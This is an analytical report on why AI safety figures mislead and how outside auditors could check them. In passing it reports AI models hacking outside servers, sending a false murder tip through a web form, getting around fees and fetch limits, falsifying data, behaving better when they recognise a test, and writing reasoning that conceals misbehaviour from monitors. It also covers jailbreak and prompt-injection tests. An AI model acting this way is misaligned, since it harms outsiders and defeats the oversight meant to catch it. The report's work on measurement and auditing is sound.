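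Comparing the institute's rate with Anthropic's is unfair. The institute gave one model a hacking challenge, deliberately left internet access on, and tested it without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. It also counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders, whereas Anthropic's July review counted break-ins and covered several models. Both rates may be right for their own conditions, but neither estimates the risk from an ordinary customer's use of Claude.

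### The October report on unintended actions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data
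- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

In one case in the second category, Claude used an online form to send a false tip about a homicide investigation, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The report's introduction says that the cases "identified to date" had minimal impact in the real world. It gives neither the number of cases nor the number of runs that Anthropic searched, so readers can't calculate a rate. The number of runs could be large, since Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the report for a software developers' forum, explains that Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times. A single bad run might therefore be one in several hundred or several thousand on that task alone.

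According to Park's summary, Anthropic first searched hacking tests that should have been offline, then tests that were deliberately given internet access. When it found nothing else as serious as the summer's incidents, it started looking for milder behaviour. It has since extended the search to lower-risk transcripts, its staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. It plans to report new cases as it finds them.

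Each of these steps could add cases but not remove any. The October report is therefore good evidence that Claude sometimes works around restrictions when it can't finish a task as instructed, but it is no evidence that Claude did so more often in October than in July. Anthropic also decided which cases were serious, so anyone comparing its count with another lab's would first have to apply the same definition of severity to both.

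### Why a careful lab can look worse

The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how much it searches and how well:

- Reported incidents = actual incidents × share of activity searched × sensitivity of the search

Suppose two labs run the same number of tests and publish everything they find. Lab A has 100 incidents, searches 10% of its records and catches 40% of the incidents in them. Lab B has 20 incidents, searches all of its records and catches 90%.

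| | Actual incidents | Share searched | Sensitivity | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Lab B | 20 | 100% | 90% | 18 |

Lab B reports 4.5 times as many incidents as Lab A, although it actually had only a fifth as many. If journalists or regulators rank the labs by these counts, Lab B has a reason to search less for incidents next year.

The same problem can arise when comparing one company's counts over time. If Lab B had previously searched as little as Lab A, it would have reported about one incident. The rise to 18 would then look like a sharp decline in safety, even though only the search had changed. Dating incidents by when they happened, instead of when the lab announced them, helps somewhat. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. If a lab has kept its old records, it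 can also apply its newest search method to them and compare the two periods on equal terms.

Outsiders' reports can help estimate how many incidents a lab's search misses. According to Park, Anthropic first discovered the use of link shorteners itself, but the operator of one such service, da.gd, also reported it. If outsiders independently report ten incidents and the lab has already found eight of them, its search seems to find about 80% of incidents. If the lab has found 40 in total, the true number is then around 50. If it had found only two of the ten, the estimate would be 200. With only ten reports, the estimate is very uncertain. It will probably also be too low, because outsiders tend to notice the incidents that are easiest for a lab to find.

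## Claims that a new AI model is safer than the last

A lab can avoid most of the problems with incident counts by giving its old and new models the same prompts and comparing the answers. Both models then have the same number of chances to produce an incident, and nobody has to estimate how many incidents a search missed. The result still depends on which old model the lab uses, which prompts it picks and who grades the answers.

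### Three measures of one update

OpenAI published three sets of results when it announced that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The last column converts the automated test scores into the same form as the other results.

| Topic | Live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated tests: acceptable responses, August GPT-5 to October version | Automated tests as a reduction |
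|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27% to 92% | 89% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50% to 97% | 94% fewer |

The update therefore reduced undesired responses about psychosis and mania by 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the measure. The company advertised the range from live traffic, although its automated tests showed larger reductions.

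The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two measures used the August version of GPT-5. If the clinicians' ratings and the live traffic had measured the same thing, we could combine them:

- Update ÷ GPT-4o = 1 − 0.39 = 0.61
- Update ÷ August GPT-5 = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35
- August GPT-5 ÷ GPT-4o = 0.61 ÷ 0.35 = 1.74

The August version would then have given 74% more undesired responses than the older GPT-4o, and part of the advertised improvement would have reversed that increase. Alternatively, the cases and graders may differ too much for their results to be combined. Clinicians' ratings of the August version would help settle this, but OpenAI didn't publish any.

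The live figures cover difficult conversations that people really had, while each automated test uses more than 1,000 conversations chosen for being hard. The live figure in the suicide row also reflects extra safeguards that the company introduced alongside the new model.

The clinicians who graded the responses agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of them, and such disagreement can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If undesired responses fell from 50% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 50% to 29%, so a 60% reduction would look like a 42% reduction.

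An automated grader is more consistent, but OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to satisfy a guide in ways a clinician would not consider helpful.

OpenAI doesn't give a confidence interval for any of the reductions. If the clinicians rated equal numbers of responses from each model and disliked half of GPT-4o's, the interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. For live traffic, OpenAI doesn't give the number of responses either. All three measures point to a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain for psychosis and emotional reliance.

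### Tests built from old failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor measure of progress because selecting cases that the older models failed biases the comparison against those models.

In an invented example, a lab's old and new models are equally safe and respond to the same 10,000 conversations. Each model has 1,000 blind spots, conversations in which it always fails, and the two models share 200 of these. In its other 9,000 conversations, each model fails 10% of the time by chance, so its overall failure rate is 19%. The lab turns the 1,900 conversations that the old model failed into a test.

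| | Failures in 1,900 test cases | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original run | 1,900 | 0% |
| Old model, run again | 1,090 | 43% |
| New model | 442 | 77% |

On a second run, the old model passes most of the 900 cases it had failed by chance, which is regression to the mean. But it still fails in all of its blind spots, while the test omits most of the new model's blind spots. The lab could announce 59% fewer failures for the new model, although the two models are equally safe. A test built from the new model's failures would make the old model look better by the same amount.

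OpenAI did run the August model again, and the 27% score for psychosis and mania comes from that second run. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise to 92%, but blind spots could. We can't tell how much they contributed without knowing which models' failures were used to build the test.

In the eleven test categories in the addendum that existed before the update, the average share of unacceptable responses fell from 19.0% to 13.6%, a reduction of 29%. In the two new categories, mental health and emotional reliance, the average fell from 61% to 5%, a reduction of 92%.

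Selection probably explains some of that gap. The company also built the older tests from failures, but presumably those of earlier models, which would handicap the August version less. However, the update targeted mental health and emotional reliance, so a fair test should also show larger gains in those areas.

Ten of the eleven older categories improved, which chance alone would rarely produce. The score for the other, extremism, fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The addendum doesn't give the number of cases, but a change that small could easily be noise even with 1,000 cases.

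The results for suicide and self-harm are the most consistent. The reductions are 47% and 44% in the two older categories on this topic, 52% from the clinicians, 61% in the newer automated test and 65% in live traffic. A reduction of roughly half seems well supported.

OpenAI warns clearly, close to the numbers, that the error rates don't represent average traffic and that the new tests may change. The problem these warnings describe is common in the field. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) write that safety tests for mental health conversations rely mainly on small, simulated sets whose relationship to real use is unknown. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in how such products are tested.

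### Two hallucination rates for one result

The addendum also reports how the update affected factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the August model had an accuracy of 46% and a "hallucination rate" of 49%. These add up to 95%, so both appear to be shares of all questions, with about 5% left unanswered.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, uses the same term for something else. It divides the wrong answers by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

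- Share of all questions: 49 ÷ 100 = 49%
- Share of questions not answered correctly: 49 ÷ (49 + 5) = 91%

After the update, accuracy was 44% and the hallucination rate was 52%, or 93% by the Artificial Analysis method. The model therefore seems to have become slightly worse at answering factual questions, even though it handled sensitive conversations better.

Dividing a model's wrong answers by the total number of questions shows how often a user will get a false answer. Dividing them by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly shows how often it guesses when it could have admitted that it didn't know. One rate can fall while the other rises. If a new model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, got 19 wrong and declined one, its hallucination rate would fall from 49% to 19% by the first method and rise from 91% to 95% by the second.

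Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more. A buyer comparing one lab's 49% with another's 91% could be looking at identical performance.

### Half as many flags

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason it gives is that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of coding work.

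OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI gave both models each conversation up to the last turn and had them produce that turn. An automated monitor then looked for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged the predecessor 73 times and Astra 34 times, a reduction of 53%.

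Both models faced the same tasks, which makes this a much better design than comparing two periods of live use. The card gives the counts but no interval. An approximate 95% interval runs from 30% to 69%, so the drop is clear, though it may not be exactly half. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, had 36% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol (42 against 66). The interval for that reduction is 6% to 57%.

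Astra might still look better than it is if it noticed that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. That difference is too small to matter much here, because even if neither model ever misbehaved in those runs, it would on its own produce a reduction of only 7% (1 − 0.904 ÷ 0.972). When the company left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. These figures would miss any cases where a model recognised a test without writing so.

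The monitor is a more serious concern because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, but that share would have to be less than half the predecessor's to explain the whole 53% difference in flags. Such a large drop seems unlikely in ordinary coding, since the strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed Astra to hide its actions. A smaller drop could still explain part of the difference.

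A new model can appear much safer than the last only because it recognises tests more often. Suppose both models misbehave in 2% of the situations they take to be real and never in a test they recognise. If the old model recognises 5% of tests and the new one recognises 50%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 1.9% to 1.0%, a 47% reduction with no change in real use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on a simulated research task. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, a reduction of more than 99%. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples across Apollo's tests contained remarks about being evaluated. Apollo also had only three days for its testing. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either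 way.

The UK AI Security Institute described a similar pattern in October 2026. When it replayed the scenario of its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may do things in an environment it takes to be fake that it wouldn't do in a real one.

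### Instructions that come with the product

Safety test results also depend on the instructions and safeguards around the model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
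| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 62% |

Users get the policy by default, so the bottom row is closer to their experience. The top row is better evidence about the model itself. Astra's advantage is large in both rows, but a headline of 82% would overstate what changed for users.

A small change in the wording of a test's instructions can have a large effect on the results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with simulated targets. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

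When an AI lab sells both an app and a developer interface, a safety score could describe either one. Anthropic publishes scores for both. The table shows the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that each model handled appropriately throughout, with Anthropic's margins of error.

| Model | Developer interface | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
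| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |

The app adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, that include guidance for these conversations. Without the system prompt, Opus 5 fails about three times as often. Someone who builds a counselling service on the developer interface gets the higher failure rate, shown in the left column, unless they add their own safeguards.

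The ranking of models can also differ between the developer interface and the app. Fable 5 scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on the developer interface, but the difference is within the margins of error. In the app, it scores well above Opus 4.8, by more than the margins of error. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's responses on suicide and self-harm had worsened in some ways, and wrote that changes to the app's instructions had largely dealt with this.

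The same distinction led to a dispute over election answers. NPR reported in November 2026 that about one in three of Claude's October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated in a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it found similar results on the website. If the results were similar there, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate.

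### Changed tests and repeated attempts

The most dramatic improvement in the Astra card is in resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test of requests for high-risk biological help, Astra resisted 97.3% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. Both 95% intervals are narrow (95.6 to 98.7% and 3.6 to 8.1%).

But automated attackers had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, as OpenAI points out, so the old model's score was bound to be low. The intervals don't correct for this. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise particular attacks but doesn't remove the old model's disadvantage.

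An outside test suggests a smaller gain. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by 49%, compared with 97% in the jailbreak test. Selection could explain the gap, but so could differences between the tests, which used different requests and included the safeguards only in SecureBio's case. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

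Labs also have to decide how many attempts to count. A lab could make its model look safer by reporting only the best of several runs. OpenAI does the opposite in a test by the security firm Gray Swan that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A scenario counts as a failure if any of 15 attacks succeeds. By this measure, Astra's failure rate was 69% lower than its predecessor's (8.5% versus 27.0%).

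This is a stricter standard, but the percentage reduction depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the two failure rates imply a chance of about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for its predecessor. After 100 attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once in 45% of scenarios against Astra and 88% against the older model, a reduction of only 49%. These figures are rough because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but a persistent attacker would probably see a smaller improvement than the published one.

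Tests change between reports as well. In September 2026, OpenAI slightly updated several of its alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3% on one that measures whether a coding agent tries to get around a blocked action. A new model that failed 5% of the updated test would have seemed no better than Sol if compared with Sol's old published figure, even though it failed 32% less often than Sol on the same test. OpenAI avoided this mistake by scoring the older models again.

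It also dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic introduced harder safeguard tests with Claude Opus 4.6. Such changes are reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show progress. But it can still reveal a decline, so developers have good reason to keep running the old tests and publish any result that gets worse.

### Anthropic's summary and its tables

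In the summary of its Opus 5 card, Anthropic introduces a new election integrity test and writes that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The test scores hardly support this. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of conversations on the developer interface, compared with 90% for Opus 4.8. In the app, Opus 5 scored 91% and Opus 4.8 scored 93%. Both differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are 3 to 5 points. Later in the card, Anthropic describes its claim as a qualitative observation that also draws on a separate set of ambiguous prompts, but the summary doesn't mention this.

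The test runs each of 12 scenarios ten times. A model that failed every run of one scenario and passed all the others would score 92%, so a score of 91% could come mostly from one weakness or from several. Runs of the same scenario are also likely to have similar results, so the margins of error are too narrow if they were calculated as if all 120 conversations were independent.

The comparison of responses to single harmful requests is much better. Anthropic tested 16 policy areas in seven languages and ran the older models on the current version of the test. It published margins of error and gave results for both the developer interface and the app. It also measured how often each model refused harmless requests, so a model couldn't look good overall by refusing everything.

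| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, developer interface | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 2.54% (± 0.13) |
| Harmful responses, app | 1.46% (± 0.14) | 1.21% (± 0.09) |
| Harmless requests refused, developer interface | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.35% (± 0.04) |
| Harmless requests refused, app | 0.47% (± 0.08) | 0.55% (± 0.06) |

The newer model gave 44% more harmful responses on the developer interface and 21% more in the app, and refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic describes the two models' performance as comparable in its summary, which is generous, but the table gives readers the figures they need to disagree. Anthropic was similarly open about Claude Sonnet 5, whose *System Card* (2026) rates the alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

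Anthropic still wrote the prompts, ran the models and defined what counts as harmful. Its table is good evidence about which of the two models did better on that test, but an outsider would need the prompts and responses to check the grading.

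## The data and tests an outside checker would need

Outsiders can rarely check a safety figure when they have only the percentage. Six kinds of information would let them find most of the errors in figures from carmakers, medical software firms and AI labs.

| Information from the company | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| A written definition of the event, with borderline examples | Unequal counting, such as comparing 1 mph bumps with more violent "minor collisions" |
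| A record of every event | Duplicates, omissions and doubtful judgements about severity, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could recheck only because it had individual crash reports |
| Exposure for each subgroup | An easy mix of conditions, such as Autopilot's freeway miles |
| Every exclusion, with its size and reason | Missing hard cases, such as unreadable eye photographs |
| Product versions and dates | Old results attached to a changed product, or a change in the equipment around it, as with the Scottish X-ray machines |
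| A baseline fixed before anyone sees the results | A baseline that moves in the company's favour, as in Tesla's revised Autopilot figures |

The records of events and exposure must use the same subgroups. Without mileage by speed limit, for instance, the institute's researchers couldn't calculate Waymo's crash rate on slow roads, and a larger total mileage would not have helped. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that extra data improves an evaluation only if it reduces uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim.

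An AI lab would also have to record which version of its classifier flagged each conversation, so that a checker doesn't mistake a change in detection for a change in misuse.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers on automated vehicles have already turned much of this into a checklist, Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare a driverless fleet's past crashes with a benchmark. Seven of its 15 authors worked for developers of automated vehicles (four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at the truck company Torc Robotics), four for insurers or the insurance institute, and four for universities or other research centres.

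The recommendations contain 43 specific items, of which the authors mark 28 as "required" and 15 as "recommended". Among other things, a study must:

- deal with differences in how the two sides report crashes
- use matching units, for example by counting crashed vehicles on both sides
- give the sources and dates of its data, where the cars drove and whether a person supervised them
- describe the method well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it
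- discuss its main sources of uncertainty and bias
- be careful about drawing conclusions on serious crashes from minor ones

If some bias remains, the authors advise researchers to try several assumptions or choose one that understates the automated system's safety. In their example, the study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, about 48% of the crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, so the result for minor crashes depended heavily on whether the researchers counted these crashes.

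Some important items on the checklist are only "recommended", including adjusting for differences in exposure, naming the system under study and explaining why the study left out certain outcomes. A study that ignored road type might still fail the required item on minimising bias, but critics would have to argue that it did. No item requires researchers to register their analysis in advance or release their data, so a company could meet every requirement with mileage figures that nobody else can check. The checklist also doesn't cover driver assistance systems, which drivers switch on and off.

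Most of the list would work for AI labs. A lab would match reporting practices by applying the same classifier and definition of misuse to both periods. It would match units by not comparing a share of users with a share of messages, and describe the deployment by saying whether a result applies to the app or the developer interface. The warning about severity also applies, because a fall in mild rule-breaking doesn't show that dangerous misuse has fallen.

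An airbag deployment gives both sides of a crash comparison the same objective marker, but conversations have no equivalent. There is also no public record of misuse against which to check a company's count, as there is for crashes.

### Standards for medical software and AI tests

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier medical guideline for diagnostic tests. More than 240 people helped to develop the new guideline.

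Several items match flaws in published accuracy figures. Researchers must explain how they handled unclear results, which would show whether a study dropped unreadable photographs. They must report how severe the disease was, which would show whether the test covered only obvious cases. They must also report any treatment given between the software's result and the final diagnosis. This matters for sepsis models, whose scores can rise because a doctor has already acted.

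Researchers don't always supply the information listed on a reporting checklist. One team left 9 of 48 entries blank when it completed *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for software that analyses sounds. The blanks include the intended sample size, the study's registration, the availability of its data and whether anyone can audit the stored outputs. Some of this may appear elsewhere in the team's paper, but a reader can see from the blanks what to look for.

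*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the number of questions and runs, the agreement between graders and the uncertainty of the results. Developers should also state what finding would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered that criterion in advance. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could still score well if the developer describes it fully.

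*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds, not only safety tests, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the model's settings. When developers and outsiders had both reported comparable results, the outsiders supplied these details 16.6% of the time and the developers 0.0%.

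Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported scores for the same pairing, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but a reader with only one score can't tell whether a gap exists.

Government bodies have begun to write guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same graders and scoring rules for every model in a comparison and checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But the guidance mainly concerns what models can do, and excludes tests of safeguards and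 of how models tend to behave. Many claims that a new model is safer are based on such tests.

### Auditing a claimed fall in misuse

Suppose a lab claims that misuse fell by 30%, from 0.1% of conversations to 0.07%. An outside team first writes down what counts as misuse, which products and weeks to cover, how to treat unclear cases and what result would contradict the claim. It files this plan with a third party before sampling any conversations, so that neither the team nor the lab can later pick the definition or period that suits it.

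The team then draws a random sample from all traffic in each period, because a sample of only flagged conversations would show how many flags were false alarms but would omit the misuse that the classifier missed.

As with crashes, the 95% margin depends almost entirely on the number of cases:

- Margin, as a share of the estimate = 1.96 ÷ √(number of cases)

A sample of 100,000 conversations with a misuse rate of 0.1% contains about 100 cases, so the margin of error is roughly 20% of that rate. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

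Comparing two periods takes more data because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of conversations in each period is approximately:

- *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Misuse rate before | Fall to detect | Conversations needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.5 million |
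| 0.01% | 30% | 1.5 million |

With only 100,000 conversations in each period, the team would expect 100 cases in the first period and 70 in the second. Even if the lab's claim were exactly right, the team would have about a 63% chance of finding a significant difference. With the expected counts, the interval for the reduction would run from 5% to 48%.

A significant result would show that misuse fell, but not that it fell by 30%. Narrowing the confidence interval for the fall to roughly 20 to 39% would require about 520,000 conversations in each period. Reading even the 296,000 conversations needed to detect the fall would take one person about 4,900 hours at one minute each, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

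### Reading more of the flagged conversations

The team can save much of this work by reading a larger share of the flagged conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Take the earlier example of a classifier that catches 80% of misuse and flags 0.18% of all traffic, including 0.1% of harmless conversations. The team reads 10,000 flagged and 90,000 unflagged conversations from each period, and weights each group by its share of traffic:

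- Misuse rate = 0.18% × misuse share of flagged sample + 99.82% × misuse share of unflagged sample

In the earlier period, the team would expect about 4,450 cases in the flagged sample and 18 in the unflagged one. It would report a misuse rate of 4.5% if it left out the weights, but the weighted rate is 0.1%. The margin of error also shrinks from 20% to about 9%. A simple random sample would need more than 400,000 conversations to get a margin that small.

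Reading 100,000 conversations per period with this method would almost certainly reveal the 30% fall. By the standard calculation, 34,000 would be enough, but that is less safe because the team would then find only about six missed cases in the earlier period and four in the later one, too few for the calculation to be reliable.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes this kind of estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person still judges a random sample from each group. If the classifier caught only 40% of misuse, the margin in the example would be 16% instead of 9%.

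Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a similar method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. Pinterest samples more heavily from posts with many views and high risk scores, then reweights the results. This made the share of violating posts in its samples 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5%.

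Sampling can rely too heavily on the risk scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very heavy use of the scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few posts carried very large weights. They also found that day-to-day changes often came more from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people posted than from sampling error, so an auditor should spread each sample over several weeks.

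Pinterest's system shows that the method is practical, but it doesn't prove the company's rates are right. The researchers all work for Pinterest, and the company keeps the actual rates for sensitive policies confidential.

### Blind labels and planted cases

The people who label the conversations should work outside the lab. They shouldn't know which period a conversation comes from or whether the classifier flagged it. Someone who knows that a conversation was flagged may look harder for a reason.

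If the labellers wrongly call even 0.05% of harmless conversations misuse, they will add about 45 false cases to the 18 real ones in the unflagged sample, and the estimated rate will rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Two more people can recheck these 63 conversations in an afternoon. The team should mix them with conversations that the first labellers considered harmless, so that the new checkers can't tell how each one was first labelled.

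A language model could do most of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that using one at Pinterest made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with people checking a random sample of the results. An auditor would need the same human check, and would preferably use a model from a different company, since the lab's own model might miss the same cases as its classifier.

Planted cases help measure what the classifier and the labellers miss. Specialists write conversations that clearly count as misuse, send them through ordinary accounts and record how many the classifier flags. If it flags 320 of 400, its sensitivity on these cases is 80%, with a margin of 4 percentage points. The random sample gives a less precise estimate, roughly 73 to 88%, because it includes only 18 missed cases. The team can also slip planted cases into the labellers' queue, but must remove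 them before calculating the misuse rate.

However, planted cases cover only the tricks the specialists thought of. If the classifier catches 80% of planted cases but the random sample suggests it catches 50% of real ones, the team should trust the random sample and write more realistic cases.

### Testing two models on the same requests

To find out whether the new model itself is safer, the team needs to give both models the same requests, and to write or collect those requests after the lab has finished training the models. Fresh requests also avoid the bias of tests built from the old model's failures.

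Testing both models on the same requests also reduces the number of requests needed. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and the new one to 7%. With separate sets of requests, the team would need about 1,350 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one shared set, if both models fail on 5% of the requests, it would need only about 610, because requests that both models handle in the same way don't add noise to the comparison.

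*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool medical researchers use to judge comparisons of two diagnostic tests. They use it to check whether each patient received both tests or was randomly assigned to one, and whether the people reading one result knew the other. For chatbots, a similar safeguard would be to hide each model's name from the graders.

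The requests must also stay secret until the test is over. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a recent precedent, a US government programme that tests models on unseen data. The programme initially covers models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet provide a check on misuse.

### Private conversations

An audit like this would require strangers to read private conversations, including some about illness, crime or abuse. One alternative is for outsiders to choose the questions and software to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories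 and totals.

The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. The team linked one category to a popular open-source project, but not to any person.

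The samples were large enough for a misuse audit. At a misuse rate of 0.1%, 250,000 conversations would contain about 250 cases, with a margin of error of about 12% of that count. But nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations, so the labelling errors would remain unknown. Anthropic warns that Claude will report a problem in every conversation if the question forces it to, and the company removed one set of Oxford's results because a badly worded question had probably made them misleading. The system also drops categories with too few conversations or users, which could hide rare kinds of misuse.

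Another option is a secure data room, where approved researchers can analyse records but can't take them away. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American digital rights group CDT, suggests this for chat logs, along with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

If each person contributes at most one conversation, a common setting for noise added to protect privacy changes each count by a typical amount of 1.4. A count of 100 cases already has chance variation of about 10, so the noise would widen the margin of error by only 1%. For a subgroup with five cases, it would widen the margin by about 18%. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold an overall rate, but a better reason to withhold results for small subgroups.

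Auditors can't examine some conversations, even in a secure room, because the lab doesn't keep them. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that checks this traffic for misuse without letting staff read it. Auditors could send planted cases through such a system, and perhaps run their own labelling software inside it. Without that access, they should report what share of traffic they couldn't examine. The Anthropic trial also left out business customers and the developer interface.

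### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Companies may also object that auditors would learn trade secrets. This objection is weaker for a misuse audit than for a full inspection of how a lab builds its models, because the auditors need conversations, classifier results and version dates, but not the model's code. They can also publish rates and each product's share of traffic without revealing total traffic.

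In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive information at the company's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For information too sensitive even for that, they suggest AI-written summaries. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a shorter or redacted one.

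Financial auditors and security testers already work under similar terms, but AI audits are less developed. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two, which would rely least on the company's word, not yet feasible. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the market they propose, but the access problem exists regardless.

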